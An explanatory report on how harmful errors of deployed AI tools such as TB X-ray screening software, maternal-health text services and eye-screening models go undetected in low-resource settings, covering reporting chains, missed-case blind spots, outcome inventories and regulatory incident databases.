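# Detecting harmful errors of deployed AI where outcomes are rarely recorded

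## How an AI error comes to light, and why it often does not

Health services and government agencies in poorer countries increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for judgements that trained staff would otherwise make, or that nobody would make at all. Many of them work in low-resource settings, where records, laboratories, connectivity or qualified staff are too scarce for anyone to check results routinely. An AI tool's error there can damage a person's health or income, and the people running the tool may never find out because they lack outcome data, meaning information on what later happened to that person. Responsibility is also usually split between a developer, which builds the system, and a deployer (a ministry, a clinic network, a charity), which puts it to use.

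Image-reading software used for screening scores an image, often a chest X-ray taken to look for tuberculosis (TB). People whose images score above a threshold go on to a laboratory test, and the rest go home. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Manila where staff raised the threshold twice within a year, partly to keep referrals down. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) announced agreements that cut the annual cost of such software by up to 65% for TB programmes in low- and middle-income countries.

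A clinician such as a nurse types symptoms into a language model and gets back possible diagnoses, tests or treatments, which the clinician may follow or ignore. Funding for AI in front-line care is growing fast. Bishop (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the foundation has committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) lists a $50 million health initiative with OpenAI among the foundation's projects in Rwanda.

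To decide who receives a benefit, an algorithm estimates each household's need from data such as housing and family size. Households whose estimated need is above a cut-off receive payments, and the rest are refused.

### The chain from error to action

A fault in one of these systems is usually corrected only after it causes harm, someone sees the harm, someone suspects the AI, someone reports the suspicion, and the report reaches a person who can act on it, for example by changing a threshold or switching the tool off. Epidemiologists describe the detection of food poisoning in the same way. In the *burden pyramid* of FoodNet, a US surveillance network, an illness enters the statistics only if the person feels bad enough to seek care and gives a specimen, and a laboratory runs the right test, identifies the organism and notifies the health department.

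A worked example shows how quickly the losses multiply. The pass rates are illustrative and come from no study. Start with 1,000 serious errors:

1. 30% of them cause harm, which leaves 300.
2. Someone sees the harm in 20% of those cases, which leaves 60.
3. Someone suspects the AI in 10% of those, which leaves 6.
4. Someone reports the suspicion 20% of the time, which leaves 1.2.
5. Half of the reports reach a person who can act, which leaves 0.6.

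So 1,000 serious errors produce, on average, 0.6 reports that can lead to action. If each error leads to such a report independently of the others, there is a 55% chance that none arrives, and the deployer may well wrongly conclude that the system is safe. If everyone who suspected the AI reported it, the average would rise only to 3. Even if everyone who saw a harm suspected the AI and reported it, and every report reached someone who could act on it, there would be at most 60 reports, because nobody saw the other 240 harms. Finding more requires looking for errors instead of waiting for reports.

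Some of the loss at the first link is good, because a clinician overrules bad advice or the patient recovers anyway. In a well-staffed hospital, a colleague who catches an error also learns that it happened, so even a harmless error can lead to a correction. A nurse working alone has no colleague to catch errors, so more of them cause harm and fewer are noticed. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* describes settings where general clinicians interpret X-rays, "if interpretation occurs at all".

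Harm is hard to see when it comes months later, at another clinic or at home, and no shared record connects it to the screening. TB is a severe case. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than ten million people develop TB each year and that more than three million of them never come to the attention of public health authorities. A patient whom software wrongly clears joins the millions whose illness no authority has recorded.

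Those three million are also why so few people would suspect the AI. They are part of the background rate of harm, meaning the deaths, treatment failures or wrong decisions that would occur without the AI. Where that rate is high, one more death does not stand out. The patient may not know that software was involved, and the staff may lack the training to tell a misreading by the software from a hard case.

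People harmed by errors in benefit decisions can also fail to notice them. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a sociology-of-law article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2024, separates "naming" (perceiving an experience as an injury), "blaming" (turning it into a grievance) and "claiming" (turning the grievance into a dispute). A family that does not know it qualified for a payment cannot take even the first step, because an algorithm's wrong refusal looks the same as a correct one.

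Reporting an error takes effort and rarely benefits the person who reports it. CDC's *Lesson 5*, a US training text on disease surveillance, lists reasons health workers fail to report cases: the time it takes, complicated forms, no incentive, no feedback, distrust of government, and a belief that the health department does nothing with the reports. All of these would also apply to an overworked nurse who has doubts about a piece of AI software. According to the same text, severe cases are reported more often than mild ones, so the reports received give a skewed picture of the errors that occur.

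The last step, acting on a report, fails when the report goes to someone without power over the system. A district supervisor can pass on a complaint, but only the developer can change the model, and the developer may be on another continent. Local oversight bodies often cannot press the matter. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a qualitative study of research ethics committees in Tanzania, found that the committees had little capacity to monitor AI research once they had approved it. Rich countries do better, but their monitoring is also incomplete. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for change.

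### Why missed cases are harder to see than false alarms

To count an AI's errors, an evaluator must compare its outputs with a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for 238 patients with advanced HIV disease at a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique. The reference standard was the TB diagnosis that clinicians had entered in the records.

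| | Clinicians diagnosed TB | Clinicians did not diagnose TB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the X-ray | 58 (true positives) | 10 (false alarms) | 68 |
| AI cleared the X-ray | 58 (missed cases) | 112 (correctly cleared) | 170 |
| Total | 116 | 122 | 238 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the AI flags, was 50% (58 of 116). Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears, was 92% (112 of 122).

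The 58 missed cases are visible here because, unusually, the AI scores played no part in care. Clinicians assessed the patients by the national protocols, looked at the X-rays themselves and made their diagnoses without the software. If the clinic had instead relied on the software and investigated only the people it flagged, the second row of the table would contain a single number, the 170 people sent home. The clinic would know that 58 of the 68 flagged patients (85%) had TB and could reasonably conclude that the tool was working well, even though half of the TB patients had gone undiagnosed.

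Screening normally runs much like that imagined clinic. People the software flags go on to a test that exposes false alarms, but people it misses are not tested. According to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026), a programme in Delhi X-rayed 168,568 residents of urban slums. The software flagged 18,377, of whom 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed TB in 877. The other 16,000 or so were false alarms. The newspaper describes no testing of the 150,191 people whom the software did not flag, and without it nobody can count the missed cases among them. The same problem arises with other uses of AI. A nurse can object if a language model suggests an absurd drug, but if it leaves out the right diagnosis, nothing on the screen reveals the omission. An auditor can look for wrong payments by visiting the households on a payment list, but the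 only record of a wrongly refused family is, at most, an application in a closed file.

Estimates of an AI system's sensitivity can depend heavily on people who were never tested. In the Ugandan screening data of Sung and colleagues, software scored X-rays from 0 to 1, and 43,886 of 52,835 people (83%) scored below 0.1 and gave no sputum, so the researchers had to assume how many of them had TB. If it was 0.1%, a figure based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone, the software's sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 was 79.1%. If it was 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity fell to 65.6%. Specificity was 94.8% in both cases. The higher assumption raises the number of TB cases among the low scorers from about 44 to about 132, and those 88 extra missed cases are many compared with the 382 that testing found, but few compared with the tens of thousands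 of people without TB.

Whether the tool looks acceptable can depend on the assumption chosen. The World Health Organization's minimum for a high-sensitivity TB screening test is 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. At the lower threshold of 0.1, the Ugandan estimate of sensitivity is 89.9% under the first assumption, just below the minimum, and 74.5% under the second.

The reference standard can be wrong too. Only 24 of the 116 TB diagnoses in Maputo had laboratory confirmation, so some of the AI's apparent misses may be clinicians' mistakes. Laboratory tests also miss cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* reports that, among people living with TB patients, a single routine sputum test found 7 of the 23 existing cases that more intensive investigation found. When the software and the sputum test both miss a case, the evaluator counts the software's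 result as correct.

An AI that was accurate when it was measured can also become less accurate through drift, which is a change after deployment in the people, the equipment or the link between inputs and truth. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in coding practice as causes, and adds that most deployed clinical AI tools never undergo systematic re-evaluation. The Ugandan and Mozambican figures suggest how large the effect of a change in patients might be. Two versions of the same product, at the same threshold, had a sensitivity of somewhere between 66% and 79% among the general public and 50% among people with advanced HIV. The comparison is rough because the reference standards differed. Still, if a clinic began to receive many more patients with advanced HIV, its tool could become less sensitive even though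 nobody had changed the software.

### What a run of clean checks can prove

A deployer who checks some cases and finds no errors can only put an upper limit on the error rate. By the usual guide, the rule of three, if n independent checks find no error, the true error rate may still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credited a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

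If the true error rate is p, a single check comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Allowing a 5% chance of being wrong, the highest error rate compatible with n clean checks satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, p is roughly 3/n once n is above about 30. Eypasch and colleagues applied this rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

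Suppose staff in the Ugandan programme had taken sputum from 300 randomly chosen low scorers and every test had come back negative. Under the rule, the rate of TB among low scorers could still have been 1%, which would mean 439 missed cases, more than the programme found. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% would take about 1,000 negative tests with no positives, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000.

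Even those numbers hold only if the checks are independent and always catch an error when there is one. Checks on 300 X-rays from one machine on one morning are not independent. If a check catches only 30% of errors, the bound rises from 3/n to about 10/n. A year without complaints gives no bound, because nobody checked the outputs and so there is no n.

### The order of the methods

Published guidance offers deployers little help. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources that described a specific monitoring method, and 9 of those sources reported using one in practice. The one official guideline among them seemed to assume that the correct answers would be available. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for evidence on clinical AI after development,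 up to February 2026, and included only 18 studies. Most of the direct evidence from live use came from high-income settings, and radiology was heavily represented.

A deployer can start by tracing where outcome information stops, since that determines which other methods are feasible. The next sources are incident reports to manufacturers and regulators, then reports from patients, health workers and communities, all of which depend on somebody noticing harm. Statistical monitoring of inputs and outputs needs no outcomes and can detect drift, but it cannot prove harm. Expert review of a random sample and re-examination of patients, including those the AI cleared, cost more but check for errors directly. When a patient has died, interviews with relatives, known as verbal autopsy, may be the only remaining source of information on the cause. Finally, comparison groups can help determine whether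 the harm would have happened without the AI, which an individual case can seldom show.

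## Tracing where outcome information stops

A deployer's first task is to draw up an inventory, which lists every kind of output the AI tool gives, what would later show each one to be wrong, and where that information ends up. This takes no statistics. Someone visits a few clinics, looks at the forms that staff actually fill in, and asks six questions about each kind of output:

1. Which outcome would show that the output was wrong?
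2. When would that outcome appear?
3. Who would see it?
4. Would anyone write it down?
5. Could anyone match that record to the output?
6. Would the matched record reach the developer?

Outcomes fall into three groups. *Returned* outcomes reach the developer matched to the AI output that came before them. *Recorded but not linked* outcomes are in a register or database, but nobody can match them to the AI's output. A shared ID number may be enough to make them useful. *Never recorded* outcomes leave no written trace, so somebody has to ask about them. One tool can have outcomes in all three groups, so the inventory needs a separate line for each kind of error.

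### A worked example: a maternal health advice line

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, developed by Jacaranda Health. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a 2025 report on a randomised trial, describes how its helpdesk works. Software reads each question and assigns it a topic and a priority. It sends automated guidance in about 86% of cases and passes the rest to trained clinical agents, who answer high-priority messages within a minute.

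The table applies the inventory to a service built this way. Its entries for what the hospital and the family record are assumptions, which a real deployer would have to check on site.

| Error | What would show it | Who sees it, and when | Record | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software rates a routine question as urgent | An agent reads the message and finds nothing urgent | The agent, within minutes | Helpdesk log | Returned |
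| The software misunderstands a question and sends unrelated advice | The woman texts again | The woman, within minutes | Helpdesk log, if she writes back | Returned, or never recorded if she gives up |
| The software rates a report of heavy bleeding as routine | An emergency admission | Family and hospital staff, within hours or days | Hospital register, which does not mention the text message | Recorded but not linked |
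| An automated answer wrongly says that a baby's reduced movement is normal | A stillbirth at home | The family, within days | None | Never recorded |

As in screening, the missed cases are the hardest to see, because agents who judge the software by the messages that reach them see only the roughly 14% that it escalated.

PROMPTS asks its users about the care they received and shares the combined answers with health facilities and managers, which can reveal a badly run clinic. But nobody can match the combined answers to particular helpdesk replies, and the surveys miss women who died before they could respond.

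PROMPTS began as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after birth, according to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*. It became a text service because there were too few staff for home visits. Texting reached more women but provided less information about outcomes, because a health worker in the home could have seen whether mother and baby were well.

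### What developers of health advice tools learn afterwards

Most recent evaluations of such tools in Africa and South Asia assess only the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) graded a chatbot's replies to questions in Nepali and rated 62.1% accurate and 13.8% inaccurate. Many of the accurate replies had other faults, such as being unsafe or too long, and only 35.1% of conversations met every criterion. The developer learned from the grading which topics produced the most bad answers, but could not learn whether anyone acted on those answers.

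*MATRI* (2026) presents a maternal health chatbot for India, tested using real users' questions, artificial questions and expert ratings. In Nigeria, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) compared health workers' replies to patients with and without help from ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Both studies show developers how good the advice was, but not what happened to the patients.

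Developers can use simulated users to test situations that would be dangerous to wait for. *SIM-UT* (2026) ran simulated conversations with three health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp. One helps South African teachers recognise hearing loss in children, and in its test a simulated parent described signs of meningitis after an ear infection. Another decides whether people in India can safely join a self-guided eight-week breathing rehabilitation programme, and its simulated user was vague about which medicines they took. The developers learned how their chatbots handle such cases, but not what happens to real patients afterwards.

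*Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) tested a maternal health assistant that runs entirely on an Android phone, for places with poor connectivity. The paper measured answer quality and whether the phone could run the model, and it acknowledges that "a sound answer to a fixed question says little about daily use". Because the assistant works offline, the developer does not even have a log of what it advised unless the phone later uploads its conversations.

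Grading answers is worth doing because it catches any error that an expert can see in the text, but it misses errors that depend on something the user left out. *MATRI* notes that users' questions are short and often lack details of symptoms. A grader may approve a reassuring reply to "I have a headache", but that reply would be dangerous if the woman asking also had very high blood pressure. Only what happened to her later would reveal the mistake.

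Outcomes are usually recorded when researchers pay to collect them. The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* could count treatment failures within 14 days at 16 Kenyan facilities because it had enrolled the patients for that purpose. Such trials are uncommon. *Protocol for a process and implementation evaluation of the SMARThealth pregnancy*, on a tablet-based decision aid for community health workers in rural India, describes high-quality, large-scale trials of digital maternity tools as rare.

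Even an organised health system can lose track of its users. *Increasing Use of a Postpartum and Newborn Chatbot* could not evaluate the chatbot's effect on health because two-thirds of the mothers went elsewhere for care after the birth.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

In Thailand, Google tested software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. This early test of an AI tool in ordinary clinics was documented in unusual detail. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

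Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses emailed the images that looked normal to them in batches covering several weeks, and typically got results one to two weeks later. Because a specialist reviewed these images too, a nurse could find out about a missed case. Software that clears a patient within minutes removes that check unless the programme deliberately keeps it.

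Google's researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to read, often because nurses had taken them in bad light. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, although nurses believed some of those images showed no disease. Slow internet delayed the uploads, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

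A laboratory test of accuracy would have found none of this. A rejected image also counts as an output in the inventory, and a healthy eye at the second clinic shows that the rejection was wrong. The first clinic would not normally hear about that, or about a patient who never made the trip. The observers noticed the problem because they were in the room. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the medical record before anyone had to travel.

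The accuracy results came two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Regional specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The software caught 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases identified by a panel of retina experts, while the regional specialists caught 84.8%. The two had almost the same specificity.

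Those figures concern what experts could see in the photographs, and don't show how many of the 2,412 referred patients reached an ophthalmologist or whose sight the programme saved. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists as an unanswered question whether an on-the-spot result makes patients more likely to follow up a referral. If the software outperforms the specialists, a programme short of money also has a reason to stop paying them to read every image. It would then have no specialist readings to compare with the software's results, and so could miss a later decline in the software's performance.

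In October 2024, Google announced that three companies, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra, would seek local approvals for the model and aim to deliver six million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Developers sometimes check a tool after release. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports the same model's accuracy after 600,000 screenings, but this was also a check of images.

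### How thin the evidence is

*Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* (Duraisaminathan Valli, Tingle and colleagues, 2026) found 475 studies, 305 from China and 5 from low-income countries. Two-thirds only built a model and tested it on data from the same source. Only 12 (2.5%) described an AI tool that could influence real patients' care. Most were pilots with little information about what happened to the tool after the study ended. Eight of the 12 had fewer than 500 participants, and the Thai study was the largest.

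The review's only deployment from a low-income country was a trial in Rwanda with 136 participants. It compared immediate with delayed referral advice after eye screening and measured how many people took up the referral, the kind of outcome that those running most deployments never learn. The review excludes studies that used only radiology images, so it does not cover the X-ray software that many TB programmes use. It also counts only publications, so it may miss monitoring that a ministry does not publish.

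The Tanzanian ethics committees that could barely monitor AI research after approving it are in no position to supply the missing outcome information. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* draws on interviews with 25 members and staff of ten committees, held between October 2023 and June 2024. The head of one secretariat cited a shortage of staff and money. Another said that the committee's database could not handle complex studies and that files sometimes went missing. One member reported that some proposals waited two or three months for a first review because there was no money for meetings. These committees oversee research, so they may never review a tool that a ministry simply buys and installs.

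US hospitals have far better records. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an American Hospital Association survey in which 58.1% of hospitals that used machine learning reported monitoring all or most of their models after implementation in 2024. Roughly another fifth monitored some or a few. About three-quarters of all US hospitals used machine learning. These self-reported figures concern models that predict risks or automate tasks such as billing, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* indicates that text-generating AI has since become more common than such models.

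Interviews suggest that "monitoring" of healthcare AI can be minimal. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, nearly all in the United States, and found no well-established monitoring system even at large academic centres. One senior hospital official recalled starting with a check once a year. A computer scientist described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. US hospitals can usually match an output to a patient's later record, so their weak monitoring shows that good records are not enough unless someone is also responsible for checking them.

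### Who holds which piece

Several organisations usually share that job, and each holds only part of the information. In an advice line built on a commercial language model, for example, the model vendor may see the text of a question but not who sent it. The app maker has the conversation and the phone number but does not know what happened next. The clinic sees the patient but does not know about the conversation. The ministry collects the clinics' totals, and the funder probably receives counts of users and messages. All five could miss an error that would be obvious if their information were combined.

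The people involved are often unsure who should answer for a failure. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, participants did not know whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would be responsible. The radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mostly wanted vendors and health providers to share the monitoring, and one warned against leaving vendors to "mark their own homework". Some deployers do not know which developer to contact. In the US survey, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

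Law can settle part of this. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, the European Union's AI Act gives both providers and deployers of high-risk systems explicit duties, while US law leaves accountability scattered. Without such duties, institutions have reasons not to look for harms. Owens and colleagues point out that courts do not always hold institutions liable for harms they say they never knew about.

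Even when everyone wants the information to flow, practical obstacles can stop it:

- **Privacy rules.** A clinic may have no legal basis for telling an app maker what happened to a patient. *MATRI*'s developers cannot publish their users' questions because of privacy and their partners' data rules, which protects the women but also keeps outside experts from checking the answers they received.
- **Paper records.** Duraisaminathan Valli and colleagues list the limited use of electronic records among the main barriers to surgical AI. To find one patient's outcome in a paper register, somebody has to go to the clinic and turn the pages.
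- **Missing identifiers.** If a patient has a different number at each facility, or none, nobody can be sure that two records describe the same person. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) describes disconnected systems in southern Africa that leave gaps in people's histories when they move between facilities or provinces. The same article mentions a South African programme that has X-rayed more than 450,000 people from 33 mobile clinics, which have driven on by the time a patient falls ill.
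- **Poor connectivity.** A clinic that struggles to upload an image in the morning is unlikely to send back outcomes in the evening.

### Cheap repairs, and the case against them

The simplest fix is a shared encounter number. When the advice line tells a woman to go to a clinic, the message includes a short number. A nurse copies it into an extra column in the register, beside the diagnosis, and once a month someone sends the numbers and diagnoses to the app maker. The app maker can then match diagnoses the clinic already records to the advice each woman received.

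However, only women whom the line sent to a clinic would have a code to show, so this method would reveal unnecessary referrals but miss women whom the line wrongly told to stay at home. To find those women, staff can ask at every emergency maternity admission whether the woman texted the line in the past week. If she did, they can note her phone number so that the app maker can look up the conversation.

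Working backwards also takes much less effort. Suppose a line serves 10,000 women, 200 of whom have an emergency admission in a year. Following every user forward would mean tracing all 10,000, while working backwards means asking 200 women one question. At two minutes each, that is less than seven hours of staff time. The method still misses women who die at home, and it can fail when a family shares a phone or the woman is too ill to answer.

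A contract term on returning data is easy to get if the ministry insists on it before signing, when it has the most bargaining power. The term could require the app maker to keep every answer with its date and software version, and the ministry to send back a short list of serious outcomes. It should also name a person who receives the results and can change the tool. In the studies reviewed by El Arab and colleagues, monitoring led to action more readily when someone was responsible for it and there was a way to correct problems.

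One objection is that recording outcomes burdens clinics for the benefit of a company. Nurses already fill in too many forms, and the developer owns the improved product. Some radiologists in the interview study felt the same about their unpaid feedback, and two thought compensation would be fair, perhaps as a discount on the product. The objection is strong against schemes that record an outcome for every user, but much weaker against a single question at emergency admissions, particularly if the developer pays for the time and tells the clinic what it changed as a result.

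The other objection is that sensitive data would go abroad. Patients could be harmed if records of pregnancies, HIV infections or abortions leaked, and a foreign company might use the records for purposes that patients never agreed to. A ministry can avoid most of this risk by doing the matching itself. The app maker sends its log to the ministry, a local team compares it with the admissions, and the ministry sends back only the faulty answers, without names or phone numbers. This requires a local team with the time and skill, which the Tanzanian interviews show can be hard to find, though comparing 200 admissions with a message log takes only a spreadsheet.

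## Incident reports to manufacturers and regulators

Someone who notices harm from a medical product can often report it to the manufacturer or a government regulator. Acting on such reports is the most basic form of post-market surveillance, the organised collection and use of safety information about products already on the market. An adverse event report is a notice that a product may have caused or nearly caused harm, so the sender does not need proof.

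Regulators designed these reporting systems for hardware such as stents and hip implants and later extended them to software. Unlike a patient with a broken hip implant, a patient whom software has wrongly cleared usually does not know that something is wrong.

### Who must report what, and when

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for reporting problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Poor design, bad labelling and user error can all make an event reportable. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, while individual doctors, nurses and patients may report voluntarily.

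The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. The agency can ask a manufacturer for more information, inspect its premises, warn the public and, in serious cases, order a recall, although companies start most recalls themselves.

The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote its *Guidance for post-market surveillance and market surveillance of medical devices* (2020) as a model for national regulation, and countries with small regulators can adopt it in stages. The guidance explicitly covers AI and counts misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and absence of treatment as possible forms of reportable harm, which suits screening software better than a rule written for broken parts. Its deadlines for manufacturers are mostly shorter than the American ones.

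| Event | US rules | WHO's model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent threat to public health | 5 working days | 48 hours |
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | 30 days | 10 days |
| Event that could have caused death or serious harm | 30 days | 30 days |

Suppose that TB software clears a man in March and a hospital finds advanced TB in May. Under WHO's model, a report would go through these steps:

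1. A nurse who connects the two events writes down the software's name and version, saves the log and a screenshot, and tells the manufacturer. She leaves out anything that identifies the patient. She may also tell the regulator.
2. The manufacturer judges how serious the event is. Because the man's health has badly deteriorated, the company has ten days to inform the regulator.
3. The manufacturer looks for the cause, and sends the regulator an update at least every 15 days until it delivers a final report.
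4. If the manufacturer finds a fault, it corrects it, perhaps with a software update, and sends a safety notice to every affected clinic. It can also ask the clinics to retest patients or review earlier results.
5. The regulator reviews the investigation. If it is not satisfied, it can warn users, require a change to the design or instructions, or force the product off the market.

The review of earlier results in step 4 is especially valuable for AI, because a single report could lead a programme to re-read thousands of stored X-rays and find other people the AI had missed. For the regulator's harder decision in step 5, WHO advises considering whether a faulty device is better than none, which it may be in a clinic where nobody can read an X-ray.

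The manufacturer's deadlines all start on the day it learns of the event. They don't help the nurse connect a diagnosis in May with a screening in March, and if she never makes that connection, the deadlines don't start.

WHO suggests that regulators with few staff appoint one contact person, review manufacturers' investigations first and add product testing later. It also suggests that testing without a specific cause may be unjustified where users can easily give feedback, since users should detect most problems. That assumption is reasonable for a thermometer but dangerous for software that misses a patient's condition, because the patient goes home and users may not learn of the error.

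### What the American reports contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports in MAUDE, from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. That is an average of just over one report per device in 14 years, although many of the devices were on sale for only part of that time.

A few products account for most of the reports. A Biomérieux system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples has 319, and a smartphone-connected blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth has 275. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But in its table, the four largest product categories account for only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. With either figure, most of the 823 devices would have had few reports or none.

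The reports also lack basic facts, and more often than reports about medical devices in general.

| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts that the paper gives for the second row come to 610 of 943, which is 65%, not 73%.)

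The missing locations matter most for AI because software can work well in one place and badly in another when the patients or the X-ray machines differ. Five reports of missed cases from one district would be a strong clue to the cause, but nobody could see that pattern in these records. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill the gaps and failed. DarioHealth recorded that one user refused to help its staff investigate, and another report describes repeated attempts to reach a user who had not replied.

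The labels on the reports can also be misleading. Only two of the 943 reports concern a death, both involving DarioHealth users, and the family did not blame the device in either case. Some of the DarioHealth "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips. The totals for deaths, injuries and malfunctions are not reliable enough to show what happened, so anyone who wants to know has to read each description.

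### Missed cases and slow decline

One missed case did get into the database. In January 2019, a hospital patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses software to assess the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart or its arteries. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury, but it investigated and concluded that an analyst had made the mistake and that the software had worked properly.

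Babic and colleagues present this as a misclassified report, because the device did not cause the injury. A deployer would probably want the report anyway, since a wrong result harms the patient just as much whether a person or the software made the mistake. Several things also have to go right before anyone reports a missed case. Here, the patient survived, returned to a hospital that could do another scan, and had doctors who compared the new result with the old one.

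Most missed cases would be hard to describe as malfunctions even if somebody noticed them, because the software may be working as advertised. A manufacturer that advertises a sensitivity of 90% has told its customers to expect the software to miss one case in ten.

A gradual loss of accuracy is even harder to report. Suppose 20 people with TB come to a clinic each month and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The number of missed cases rises from two a month to four. No patient's record shows which two misses are due to the decline, so a nurse has no specific event to report. The decline is visible only in the monthly total of missed cases, which nobody at the clinic knows.

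Babic and colleagues make the same point with software that predicts risk. If it estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty. Reports about individual patients cannot reveal this unless somebody combines their results.

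WHO asks manufacturers to check periodically, for example monthly, whether incidents are becoming more frequent or more severe. These checks would reveal that software was getting worse if users reported a steady share of missed cases, but if users report almost none, the trend stays flat despite the decline.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the regulator every three months about significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the product. They acknowledge that those conditions can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. That seems especially likely when a clinic replaces its X-ray machine and the manufacturer is on another continent. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and the reporting rules give nobody a reason to mention that they do.

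### Why counting reports gives no error rate

The number of reports depends on how often people use the product, how often it makes an error and how often someone reports the error:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors reported

To work out the error rate, a regulator has to know the number of reports, the number of uses, and the share of errors that users report. MAUDE contains only the number of reports. Ten reports could come from a product with 100,000 uses and 1,000 errors, of which users reported 1%, or from a product with a million uses and 100 errors, of which users reported 10%. The error rate is 1% in the first case and 0.01% in the second.

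Many AI developers could supply the number of uses, since software can count the images or questions it processes. The share of errors that get reported is much harder to find because it requires an independent count of the errors, such as one from expert review of a random sample. A product with many reports may even be relatively safe. Babic and colleagues point out that the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent about filing them.

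When a smaller share of errors is reported, a problem also has to be larger before a regulator is likely to hear of it. In the illustrative chain from error to action, 1,000 serious errors led to an average of 0.6 useful reports. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 serious errors to give a 95% chance of at least one useful report. The Ugandan screening programme may have had as many as 132 people with undetected TB among its lowest scorers, and the chance of a useful report about any of them would be about 8%.

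### Searching for incidents in other countries

A ministry about to buy an AI tool might want to know whether the tool has harmed anyone elsewhere. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, show how hard it is to find out. They surveyed 20 regulatory databases as they stood in May 2025. Most were hard to search, and most did not mark which devices used AI. Several regulators withheld some or all of their data from the public. Regulators usually kept approvals, incidents and recalls in separate databases that used different terms.

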